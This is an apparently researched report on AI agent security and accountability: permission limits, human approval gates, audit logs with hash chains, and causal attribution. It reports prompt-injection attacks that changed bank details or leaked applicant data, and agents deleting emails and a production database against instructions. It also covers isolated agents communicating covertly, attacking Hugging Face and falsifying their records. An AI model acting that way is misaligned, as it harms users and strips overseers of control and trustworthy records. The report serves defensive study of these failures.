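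Most of the attacks that still succeeded used permissions that the task needed. An agent that pays bills must be able to send money, but that permission does not determine who should receive it. About half of the successful attacks in Alhindi's test sent money to the attacker in this way. Similarly, when *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a fully compromised model, 14 of the 18 attacks that got past its limits involved the same type of action as the user's task. AgentCap also checks where the recipient's name came from. It allows a payment if the name appears in the user's request or another trusted source, and refuses it if the name appears only in an untrusted email. This works only if whoever writes the rules labels every source correctly.

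Rules about tool calls may not be enough for an agent with an administrator's powers. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a check before each action reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 43.6%. A sandbox, which confines a program to one part of a computer, accounted for much of the further reduction. When the researchers ran 66 of the attacks against a real sandbox, 7.6% succeeded. A coding agent with a command line, like the one at PocketOS, probably needs both checks and a sandbox.

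Most of the attacks in these tests were fixed in advance, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. The tests also measure attacks, whereas nobody attacked PocketOS. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) comes closer to the PocketOS case by measuring how often agents use authority that the task does not need. Training agents to show restraint reduced the rate of such use by 6.99 percentage points in a study of 400 tasks. Tu and Tu recommend this training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes, not as a replacement for them.

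### Lost usefulness

Limits on access reduce task completion in ordinary use more than the table suggests. With no attack under way, AgentCap lowered the completion rate on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On seL4, the rate fell from 68% to 58%. Alhindi reports that this drop was not statistically significant, but the test had only 37 tasks without an attack, too few to rule out a real loss. Alhindi took each agent's permissions from the benchmark's own solutions. A real deployer would not have such solutions, and would have to grant more access or accept more failed tasks.

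The evidence on Progent conflicts. Shi and colleagues found that it preserved agents' usefulness, but when Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it on a later version of AgentDojo, an agent using it completed 68% of tasks when not under attack, compared with about 81% for an unprotected agent. Its rules often blocked legitimate calls whose details the model had not predicted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had an interest in showing that their own system did better, but they used the software Progent's developers released.

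Rules can also block work by accident. AgentCap's checking tool found that under one set of customer service rules, no agent could delete a customer's record, because one rule required a permission that another excluded. A company that finds such a mistake only after deployment may be tempted to simply give the agent full access.

### Permissions that combine in unforeseen ways

Each agent in a team can have modest access while the team as a whole has too much. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, reach private data, and change something or send information out. Alhindi built a team of five agents to process invoices, each of which followed the rule. But the agent that read suppliers' emails passed text to others that could see private records and change bank details.

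To test the danger, Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a hidden request to change the supplier's account. The request reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of them the agent changed the account. No payment went to the wrong account during the test, but the next one would have. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the hidden request reached no agent. This works for invoices because they have predictable fields, but it would not help a team that has to summarise customers' letters.

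Peters-Gill and colleagues found a related failure in a team whose agents all used CaMeL. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent put a summary of the data into its request to a messaging agent, which treated everything in that request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately. Protecting each agent did not guarantee the team was safe, though the failure seems rare. Only 0.2% of attacks in their benchmark succeeded against teams with ordinary CaMeL.

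A permission can also have uses that nobody considered when granting it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared service for installing software, and that many went on to attack Hugging Face. To exchange messages, the agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing software. METR understands that the service's design did not explicitly keep different users' activity separate.

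Narrowing each agent's permissions would not have closed this channel unless it removed access to the service altogether. Saltzer and Schroeder addressed this problem with a separate principle, that users should share as little as possible because anything they share might carry information between them. OpenAI could have followed it by giving each agent its own copy of the service, though this would have required more computing and upkeep. Alhindi's method checks a whole team for such channels by identifying tools that one agent can write to and another can read from. It would identify a software service as a channel only if the person describing the service knew that using it left traces other agents could see.

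## When must a person confirm what an agent is about to do?

A person should confirm an AI agent's action in advance if the action could do serious harm and would be hard to undo, such as deleting a database or making a large payment. Limits on access do not remove this need, because an agent that pays bills has to be able to send money. But asking a person to approve everything makes approval less useful, since people who get hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them.

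### Telling an agent to ask first

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox but to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting them anyway. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, then ran to the computer hosting it. Willison (2026) quotes her explanation that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. Compaction replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary, because a model can process only so much text at once. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

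An instruction to ask first is only part of the text that a model processes, so the model can lose it or fail to follow it. PocketOS's written rules against destructive commands had the same weakness. A confirmation point is a step in the surrounding software that blocks an action until a person approves it. If Yue's email service had held each deletion until she pressed a button, losing the instruction would not have mattered. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies this kind of approval as the only control that pauses an agent so that a person can decide.

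### How a confirmation point works

Suppose a hotel's agent is tidying the customer database and tries to delete 4,000 records that look like duplicates.

1. A program between the agent and the database intercepts the request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a program of this kind, which can forward an agent's tool call, block it or hold it for a person.
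2. The program classes the action by how much damage it could do and whether anyone could undo it. The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The agent could read a record at once, but the deletion would have to wait.
3. A member of staff sees the request with its context. A good request would explain that 300 of the records belong to guests with future bookings and that the last backup is a week old. IMDA recommends short, clear requests that state the risk, because reviewers may struggle to interpret long logs.
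4. The member of staff approves or refuses. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written reason as well. If nobody is available to answer, the program should refuse the action.
5. The program runs exactly what the person approved, and records the request, the decision and who made it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend a new check if any details change after the review. Otherwise, an agent could get approval to delete 4,000 records and then delete 40,000.

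Classifying actions correctly is difficult. Yan's program used a language model to sort tools by their descriptions. In a simulation of rules that block whole categories of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in blocked categories. It also classified each tool as a whole rather than each call. That would work badly for a command line, since an agent can use the same tool to list a folder or erase a disk.

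The approval also has to come through a channel that the agent cannot use. If a hosting company's programming interface accepted a second command as confirmation, an agent with the right token could send both.

### Which actions need approval

IMDA recommends approval for four kinds of action:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making final medical or legal decisions, or doing anything that could create liability.
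- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Actions that a user wants to check**, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend human approval for any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, network egress (sending data out of the organisation's network) and the deletion of critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would have protected the firewall logs in their hypothetical example of a malicious employee.

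The six agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that underestimates an action's danger is also likely to underestimate the need to ask about it. Operators have an advantage over designers because they know which of their own records are critical.

Companies will still have to narrow these lists. IMDA's list includes sending messages, but a customer service agent may send hundreds a day. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, can read files without approval, but by default it needs approval to edit files, run shell commands or contact outside websites. Users can relax these settings for low-risk projects. CodeBuddy can still require approval for a command that looks suspicious, even if the user has permanently allowed similar ones.

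### The EU's human oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it safely with a stop button or something similar, whereas Yue could only send messages, which the agent ignored.

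Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Its closest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can make exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

The duty will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The stand-alone category covers systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. It would probably include an agent that shortlists job applicants, but not a coding agent like the one at PocketOS.

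Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. Their criticism seems fair, because a deployer who gives one employee 500 decisions a day creates much of the problem, and a provider's warning will not give that employee more time to review each one.

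### How well people review requests

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed events that the aid did not report, and sometimes followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. With AI agents, habit probably adds to this bias, because approving a request without reading it usually has no bad consequences.

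The largest body of data on approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These rates alone do not prove carelessness, since even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched it off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

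Anthropic also tested reviewers directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

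Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Still, independent researchers have also found that people approve many actions they should question.

Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these unrequested actions. Another group set rules in advance, but 81% of their rules told the agent to ask for approval. This group approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because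 users can welcome actions they didn't request. For example, most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

Professional developers also approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavier use of agents could explain part of this difference, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used them.

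*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people may approve requests too readily because they are tired or under pressure to finish. A string of approvals is therefore weak evidence that they trust the agent. The requests are also often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to their files.

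Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often. That may be a sensible way to supervise an agent that goes wrong slowly, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, because an agent deleted it with one command.

### Why fewer requests can stop more harm

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, and 20 of the 20,000 requests it makes over 100 days are harmful. A reviewer who sees every request pays little attention and catches 4 of the 20 harmful ones. Another reviewer sees only the 10 irreversible requests each day, which include all the harmful ones, and catches 18.

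| Over 100 days | Reviewing everything | Reviewing only irreversible requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests caught | 4 | 18 |
| Harmful requests that pass | 16 | 2 |

With an hour a day each, the first reviewer can spend 18 seconds on each request and the second can spend six minutes. About one in 50 of the requests the second reviewer sees is harmful, so refusing a request is less unusual for them than for the first.

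The result depends on whether the reviewer sees the right requests. If a fraction *s* of the harmful requests is among the irreversible ones, the number that pass is 20 × (1 − 0.9*s*). When *s* is one half, 11 pass. The narrower review does better as long as *s* is above about 22%. A company can therefore misclassify some actions and still gain from asking less often, but the requests nobody reviews will need some other protection.

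A catch rate of 20% is close to what Anthropic measured, but 90% is optimistic. Even with the best interface in Hossain's study, participants approved 24% of unsafe requests. At that rate, people would approve about five harmful requests in the example.

### The moral crumple zone

A person who approves a harmful action can become a moral crumple zone, blamed for it without having had a real chance to stop it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, much of the blame fell on operators who had struggled to understand what an automated system was doing.

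In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for inadequate oversight of its drivers. Research on automation bias had already given Uber reason to expect that someone who watches a car drive itself for hours will stop paying attention.

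A person who approves an agent's requests can be in much the same position. The company can point to the recorded approval, even if the person had only a few seconds to interpret an obscure command. The reply on Cursor's support forum came close to this when it pointed to the manual confirmation settings.

The researcher Kate Crawford has a different worry, that companies escape responsibility by blaming the algorithm (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). California's AB 316 rules out that defence but still lets a defendant blame another person, so an agent's developer could have more reason to blame whoever clicked "approve". If that person was an employee, their employer would normally pay for the mistake but could still dismiss them. A private user would have no employer to pay.

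### Giving the approver real control

More informative requests can make approval more than a formality. Hossain and colleagues tested such requests on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an ordinary request looks harmless. The improved request includes the user's original instruction and a note that the file was built from raw invoice data.

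Participants approved 55% of unsafe actions with the ordinary confirmation request, 24% with the improved one, and 32.5% with a complete log of the agent's steps. The study was too small to establish that the improved request was better than the log. With the improved request, participants also took about twice as long as with the ordinary one (33 seconds against 16) and approved slightly fewer harmless actions. That extra time is manageable for ten requests a day but not for 200.

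For PocketOS, the content of the confirmation request could have been decisive. If Cursor had shown only the command, the user would have had to work out what a web request containing a volume's ID would do. Railway hosted the volume, so it was better placed to explain that the command would delete a live database.

People also need time to decide, and being able to undo an action gives them more. Under Railway's 48-hour delay, for instance, a customer who approved a deletion by mistake could reverse it the next morning. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone, so that people know when to slow down.

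Automated screening can handle routine requests. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve something dangerous. It is meant to block an agent that gets an authentication error and starts searching for other tokens, which is close to what happened at PocketOS. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands decisions back to the user.

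In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which agents had exceeded their instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Screening out routine requests can make that review more manageable. Screening also makes it harder to blame a user for an action that only the classifier approved.

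The strongest reply to Elish's worry is to make the company responsible for whether its approval process works. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. But a low rejection rate is ambiguous, because the agent may simply make few mistakes. A company could learn more by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its testers, and measuring how many reviewers refuse it. If most approve it, the company has good reason to redesign the process and would struggle to persuade a court that a real accident was mainly the fault of the employee who clicked "approve".

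## What must be recorded, and can the records be trusted?

An audit record should let an outsider reconstruct what an AI agent did, on whose authority and with what information. Investigators cannot make up for a poor record by running the agent again, because identical prompts can lead to different actions, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies point out. Outsiders also need a way to tell whether the agent or the company that runs it has altered the record.

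### What an investigator needs

Suppose the hotel agent from the earlier example had gone ahead and deleted the 4,000 apparent duplicates, including the 300 records of guests with future bookings. A full record of that one action might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry | What nobody can settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, model version and settings | Records agent 2, model version of 3 March, approval required for deletions | Whether the version had a known fault, and whether someone had switched approval off |
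| Instructions | "Remove duplicate guest records." Standing rule: keep any guest with a future booking | Whether the agent went beyond its task |
| What the agent read | A guest list from 2 May with no bookings column | Whether the agent overlooked the bookings or never had them, and whether the list contained a hidden instruction |
| Tool call and result | 14:02:07, delete 4,000 listed records. Result: 4,000 deleted | Whether the database did what the agent requested or removed more |
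| Permission used | Key 17, which the IT manager created for this task on 1 May | Whether someone gave the agent this power or it found a key meant for something else |
| Approval | Duty manager, 14:02:01, nine seconds after a request that did not mention bookings | Whether a person agreed, and what that person knew |
| Messages between agents | 13:58, checking agent to records agent: "All 4,000 are duplicates" | Which agent introduced the mistake |

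If the record contained only the tool call, the agent would look solely responsible. The other fields point investigators to whoever prepared the list without bookings and whoever designed the uninformative approval request. At PocketOS, a record of the approval settings could show whether a person had a chance to stop the deletion.

The usual log of an agent's work is a transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one as containing the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. In the hotel's case, a transcript would probably omit the permission and the approval, the two fields most useful for understanding the people's part in it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly criticises logs that cover only technical events, arguing that many serious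 failures in work shared between people and AI come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. A log could mark the hotel's deletion as "approved" without showing that the manager had no reason to suspect a problem.

### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use.

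Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of an agent that shortlists job applicants would have to work out which events are relevant. Tool calls and approvals seem to qualify, but the article does not mention them.

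Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require providers and deployers to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current wording of both articles. Other law, especially data protection law, can change the retention period. A provider must also give a competent authority access to its logs on a reasoned request.

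Six months is short compared with the ten years a provider must keep its technical documentation. A job applicant who learns after a year that an agent rejected them may find that the company has lawfully deleted the log, and a court cannot then order the company to disclose it. Limiting the duty to logs "under their control" could also leave gaps. If the deployer holds the approvals and a cloud company holds the tool results, neither has the whole record.

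None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a July amending law, postponed them. Under the new timetable in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, the same dates as the human oversight duty. The regulation's preamble cites delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

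Papers written before the postponement may give the old date. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), written in April, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the most significant high-risk requirements. That was correct at the time, but the logging duties are not yet in force.

These articles will probably not apply to coding agents like the one at PocketOS, even after 2028. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions.

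### What official guidance asks for

Guidance on AI agents is more specific. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which separate agents plan the work, retrieve information and carry out a payment, and the result is wrong. Because the logs are fragmented, it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error, or to show that the organisation followed the rules. The agencies also warn that tools may operate outside what an organisation monitors. For example, an agent's log might show a call to a payment service but not what the service did next.

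The agencies recommend that developers build in logging by default and keep a unified log of all exchanges between agents. Logs should show tool calls and their results in human-readable form, along with the information the agent retrieved. Operators should also log every change to an agent's identity or privileges. To make the records harder to falsify, the agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that several independent monitoring systems compare agents' reports with the system's own logs.

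Australia's federal government also has a standard for agents used by its own agencies. It requires auditable logs of an agent's reasoning so that people can review and approve what it does. Agencies should monitor changes in an agent's authorisations as well as its behaviour, and secure its logs when they retire it. The emphasis on reasoning is questionable, because in the hotel's case records of the permission and the approval would settle more questions than the model's explanation of its actions. The standard also calls for limits on what an agent's memory retains, since unnecessary data can leak. Logging everything an agent reads would undermine that aim, so agencies have to choose what to keep.

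### How a hash chain exposes changes

A log that an administrator can freely edit is weak evidence when the administrator's employer is the defendant. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from a piece of data. In a chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before it:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

Here *eᵢ* is the entry, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous entry's hash, and *H* is the hash function. Real hash functions take too long to compute by hand, so suppose *H* multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the payment in the new entry, and takes the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts from a hash of 0. An agent makes three payments, and someone later changes the second from $450 to $45 to hide an overpayment.

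| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Payment after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 23 | $120 | 23 |
| 2 | $450 | 96 | $45 | 79 |
| 3 | $80 | 49 | $80 | 7 |

For the second entry, 31 × 23 + 450 is 1,163, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 97. If the editor changes the $450 to $45, the remainder is 79, so the entry no longer matches its stored hash. The editor could replace that hash and the later ones too, but the chain would then end in 7 instead of 49. Anyone outside the company who had received the number 49 on the day of the payments would know that the records had changed. Without that outside copy, someone who can rewrite the whole chain can make it consistent again, and the hashes won't reveal the change.

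The example function has only 97 possible results, so it would not detect a change from $450 to $547. SHA-256, which is widely used in practice, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same result. Linking records in this way is a well-established method that Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described in 1991. Their company later printed hashes in The New York Times, where no customer could alter them.

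Many systems seal each log entry with a cryptographic signature as soon as it is written, a technique arksher describes in *Can You Prove Your Log Wasn't Edited?*. A signature protects the record only if the agent cannot use the signing key, so the program that carries out the tool calls should hold the key and sign the entries, on a machine the agent cannot control.

If the chain is intact and its last hash matches the outside copy, nobody has altered the entries since the outsider received that copy. But the entries may have been false from the start. If faulty software recorded the $450 payment as $45, the chain would preserve the error. An accurate log can also mislead. In the six agencies' example of a hijacked procurement agent, the log correctly named the agent, but an attacker was using that agent's identity.

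An intact chain also does not prove that the record is complete, because an action that nobody logged leaves no visible gap. The best way to check that a record is both true and complete is to compare it with another organisation's records. A bank statement would reveal a misrecorded or missing payment, since the bank does not rely on the agent's log. Railway could likewise confirm the PocketOS deletion from its own records.

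### Protecting the recording system

A hash chain protects entries only after the recording software has written them. Rein (2026), a researcher at METR, argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should protect the software too. Rein says that current agents are still relatively bad at concealment and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. In one case Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, though the run went on for another two and a half hours.

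Such evidence is useful only while the agent cannot interfere with it. Rein wants companies to treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, as if a hostile outsider had sent them. For instance, software that displays a transcript should not run anything in it, and a model that reviews one should not follow instructions in it. Rein also wants companies to treat the systems that record and display agents' work as security-critical infrastructure. That would probably mean letting very few people change those systems, keeping them out of agents' reach, and paying specialists to attack them regularly.

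Some evidence already supports this view. METR (2026) found that agents falsified some of their own records during the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week tests in 2026 in which specialists probed the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

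The specialists were looking for weaknesses, so their success doesn't show that an agent would find the same ones unaided. But a company that waits for agents to get good at hiding their actions may not notice when that happens, because its records would look normal. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the PocketOS agent tried to hide the deletion. Rein's advice may seem excessive for an ordinary business agent, but the basic protections are worthwhile even for a small firm, because they also stop an intruder or an embarrassed employee from editing the log.

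### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

A complete record can seriously intrude on privacy. An agent that answers a clinic's email reads about patients' symptoms, and a full log copies those details to a second place where thieves or curious staff might find them. Records of approvals also let an employer measure how long each worker spends on a request.

The clinic can limit the damage by deleting routine records after a fixed period and keeping them longer only when something has gone wrong. It can also encrypt the contents so that opening them takes two people, one from outside the team that runs the agent. Handing the records to an outside custodian would make it harder for the clinic to tamper with them, but custodians can be attacked too. METR reports in its *Updates* that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

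Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the link to the next one. To delete emails without breaking the chain, the clinic can store them separately and put only their hashes in the chain. It should also combine each email with a random value before hashing it, and delete that value along with the email. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message, such as a phone number, and confirm the guess by calculating its hash. After the deletion, investigators could still establish that the agent read an email at 14:02, but not what was in it.

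Records can also reveal trade secrets, such as a company's instructions to its agent or the design of its tools. This is a good reason not to publish the records, but companies should still keep them. Osborne Clarke explains that under the amended AI Act, authorities that obtain logs must treat them as confidential. This helps companies more than victims, who may need a court order to see the same logs.

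Storing the records need not be expensive. Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, and each task produces 4 megabytes of text. Six months of records would take up about 730 gigabytes and cost roughly $15 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. But if an agent takes 200 steps per task and the software saves the whole conversation again at every step, each task takes up about 400 megabytes and the monthly bill approaches $1,500. Saving only what is new at each step avoids the extra cost without losing any information. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend storage-efficient logging because agents' logs are often repetitive.

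Even the smaller log grows by 4 gigabytes of text a day, far more than anyone could read. This is manageable after a known accident, because an investigator who knows when a database disappeared can search for the deletion and read the entries around it, as long as the log stores the time, tool and permission as separate fields. Harm that nobody has noticed is much harder to find. The six agencies recommend combining automated analysis with human review, but a language model doing the analysis has to read text that the agent wrote, and a hidden instruction in that text could mislead the model. A company should therefore not rely on automated review as the only check on an agent that can do serious damage.

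## How can one tell which party's act caused the harm?

In the simplest case, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and it is usually enough when one agent sends one bad command. It often fails for teams of agents, where two commands may each have been enough to do the damage. More careful definitions of cause can handle such cases, and researchers have built software that applies them to agents' records. The results still depend on an accurate record and a sound description of how the system worked, and they do not settle who should pay.

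### Three losses that the but-for test handles badly

Suppose a wholesaler's agents pay its suppliers, and the wholesaler loses $40,000 on each of three days.

Two checking agents both approve a fraudulent invoice before 5 p.m., when the payment software releases every payment that has at least one approval. By the but-for test, neither approval caused the loss, because the money would still have gone if either agent alone had refused. This is absurd, because if both had refused, the money would have stayed in the account.

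A purchasing agent mistakenly orders a bank to send an account's whole balance to a stranger. A second later, a refunds agent sends an identical order, which the bank refuses because the account is empty. Without the purchasing agent's order, the refunds agent's order would have gone through, so neither order was necessary for the loss and neither passes the but-for test. The bank statement still shows that the purchasing agent's order emptied the account.

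Suppose a supplier's bank details change, and a monitoring agent that is supposed to freeze payments in such cases sends nothing. A payment agent then pays the supplier's invoice, as its rules allow, and the money goes to a thief. The missing freeze passes the but-for test, since a freeze would have saved the money. But too many other omissions also pass, because the finance director or anyone else with the login could have frozen the payment. A program that searches for causes by deleting one logged message at a time cannot find the missing freeze, because the log has no entry for it to delete.

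### Two better tests

The American legal scholar Richard Wright developed a fix in 1985 called the NESS test. Under this test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. On Monday, one agent's approval, the release rule and the money in the account formed a sufficient set, which would not have been sufficient without that approval. The same is true of the other approval, so both are causes. The refunds agent's order on Tuesday is not a cause, because it could take money only if the account still had some. On Wednesday, the payment order and the missing freeze were both necessary parts of a sufficient set.

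The difficulty is that people can disagree about what "sufficient" means. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, an introduction written with law in mind, offers equations as a way to avoid such ambiguity. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, published their first definition of this kind in 2001. A simpler version comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, and an investigator would apply it in four steps:

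1. Describe the incident with variables, and write an equation for how each one depends on the others.
2. Check that the suspected cause and the harm both happened.
3. Change the suspected cause and recalculate the outcome. The investigator may hold any other variables at the values they actually had, but may not give them new ones. The suspect passes if some choice of held variables makes the harm disappear.
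4. Remove anything from the suspected cause that the result does not need. Otherwise "sending the order and updating the calendar" would count as a cause.

The third step resolves Tuesday's loss. Let *S₁* and *S₂* be 1 if the purchasing agent and the refunds agent sent their orders, *T₁* and *T₂* be 1 if those orders took the money, and *L* be 1 if the wholesaler lost it. The equations are:

*T₁* = *S₁*

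*T₂* = 1 if *S₂* = 1 and *T₁* = 0, and otherwise 0

*L* = 1 if *T₁* = 1 or *T₂* = 1, and otherwise 0

Both agents sent their orders, but only the purchasing agent's order took any money, so *T₂* was 0. If the investigator holds *T₂* at 0 and changes *S₁* to 0, both *T₁* and *L* become 0, so the purchasing agent's order is a cause. Changing *S₂* to 0 does not prevent the loss, whatever the investigator holds fixed, so the refunds agent's order is not a cause.

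Only changing both approvals would have prevented Monday's loss. Under the definition, the pair is the cause, and each approval is "part of a cause". Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one by this definition.

The earlier versions let the investigator set other variables to values they never had, which sometimes gave odd results. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under these versions, B's two voters are not causes of A's victory, but they become causes if a third candidate, for whom nobody voted, is added. The 2015 version does not have this problem.

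The NESS test and the equations often give the same answer. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test matches the then-current Halpern–Pearl definition. All the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered meet these conditions. A lawyer who accepts the NESS test therefore has some reason to accept the equations too.

Either test is only as good as the model, or description of the incident, that it is applied to. In an example in Halpern's 2015 paper, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause, although legal practice would typically favor treating B as a contributor. Halpern's 2014 paper observes that disputes about causes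 are often really disputes about the model, and counts it as an advantage that the method makes people argue about the model openly.

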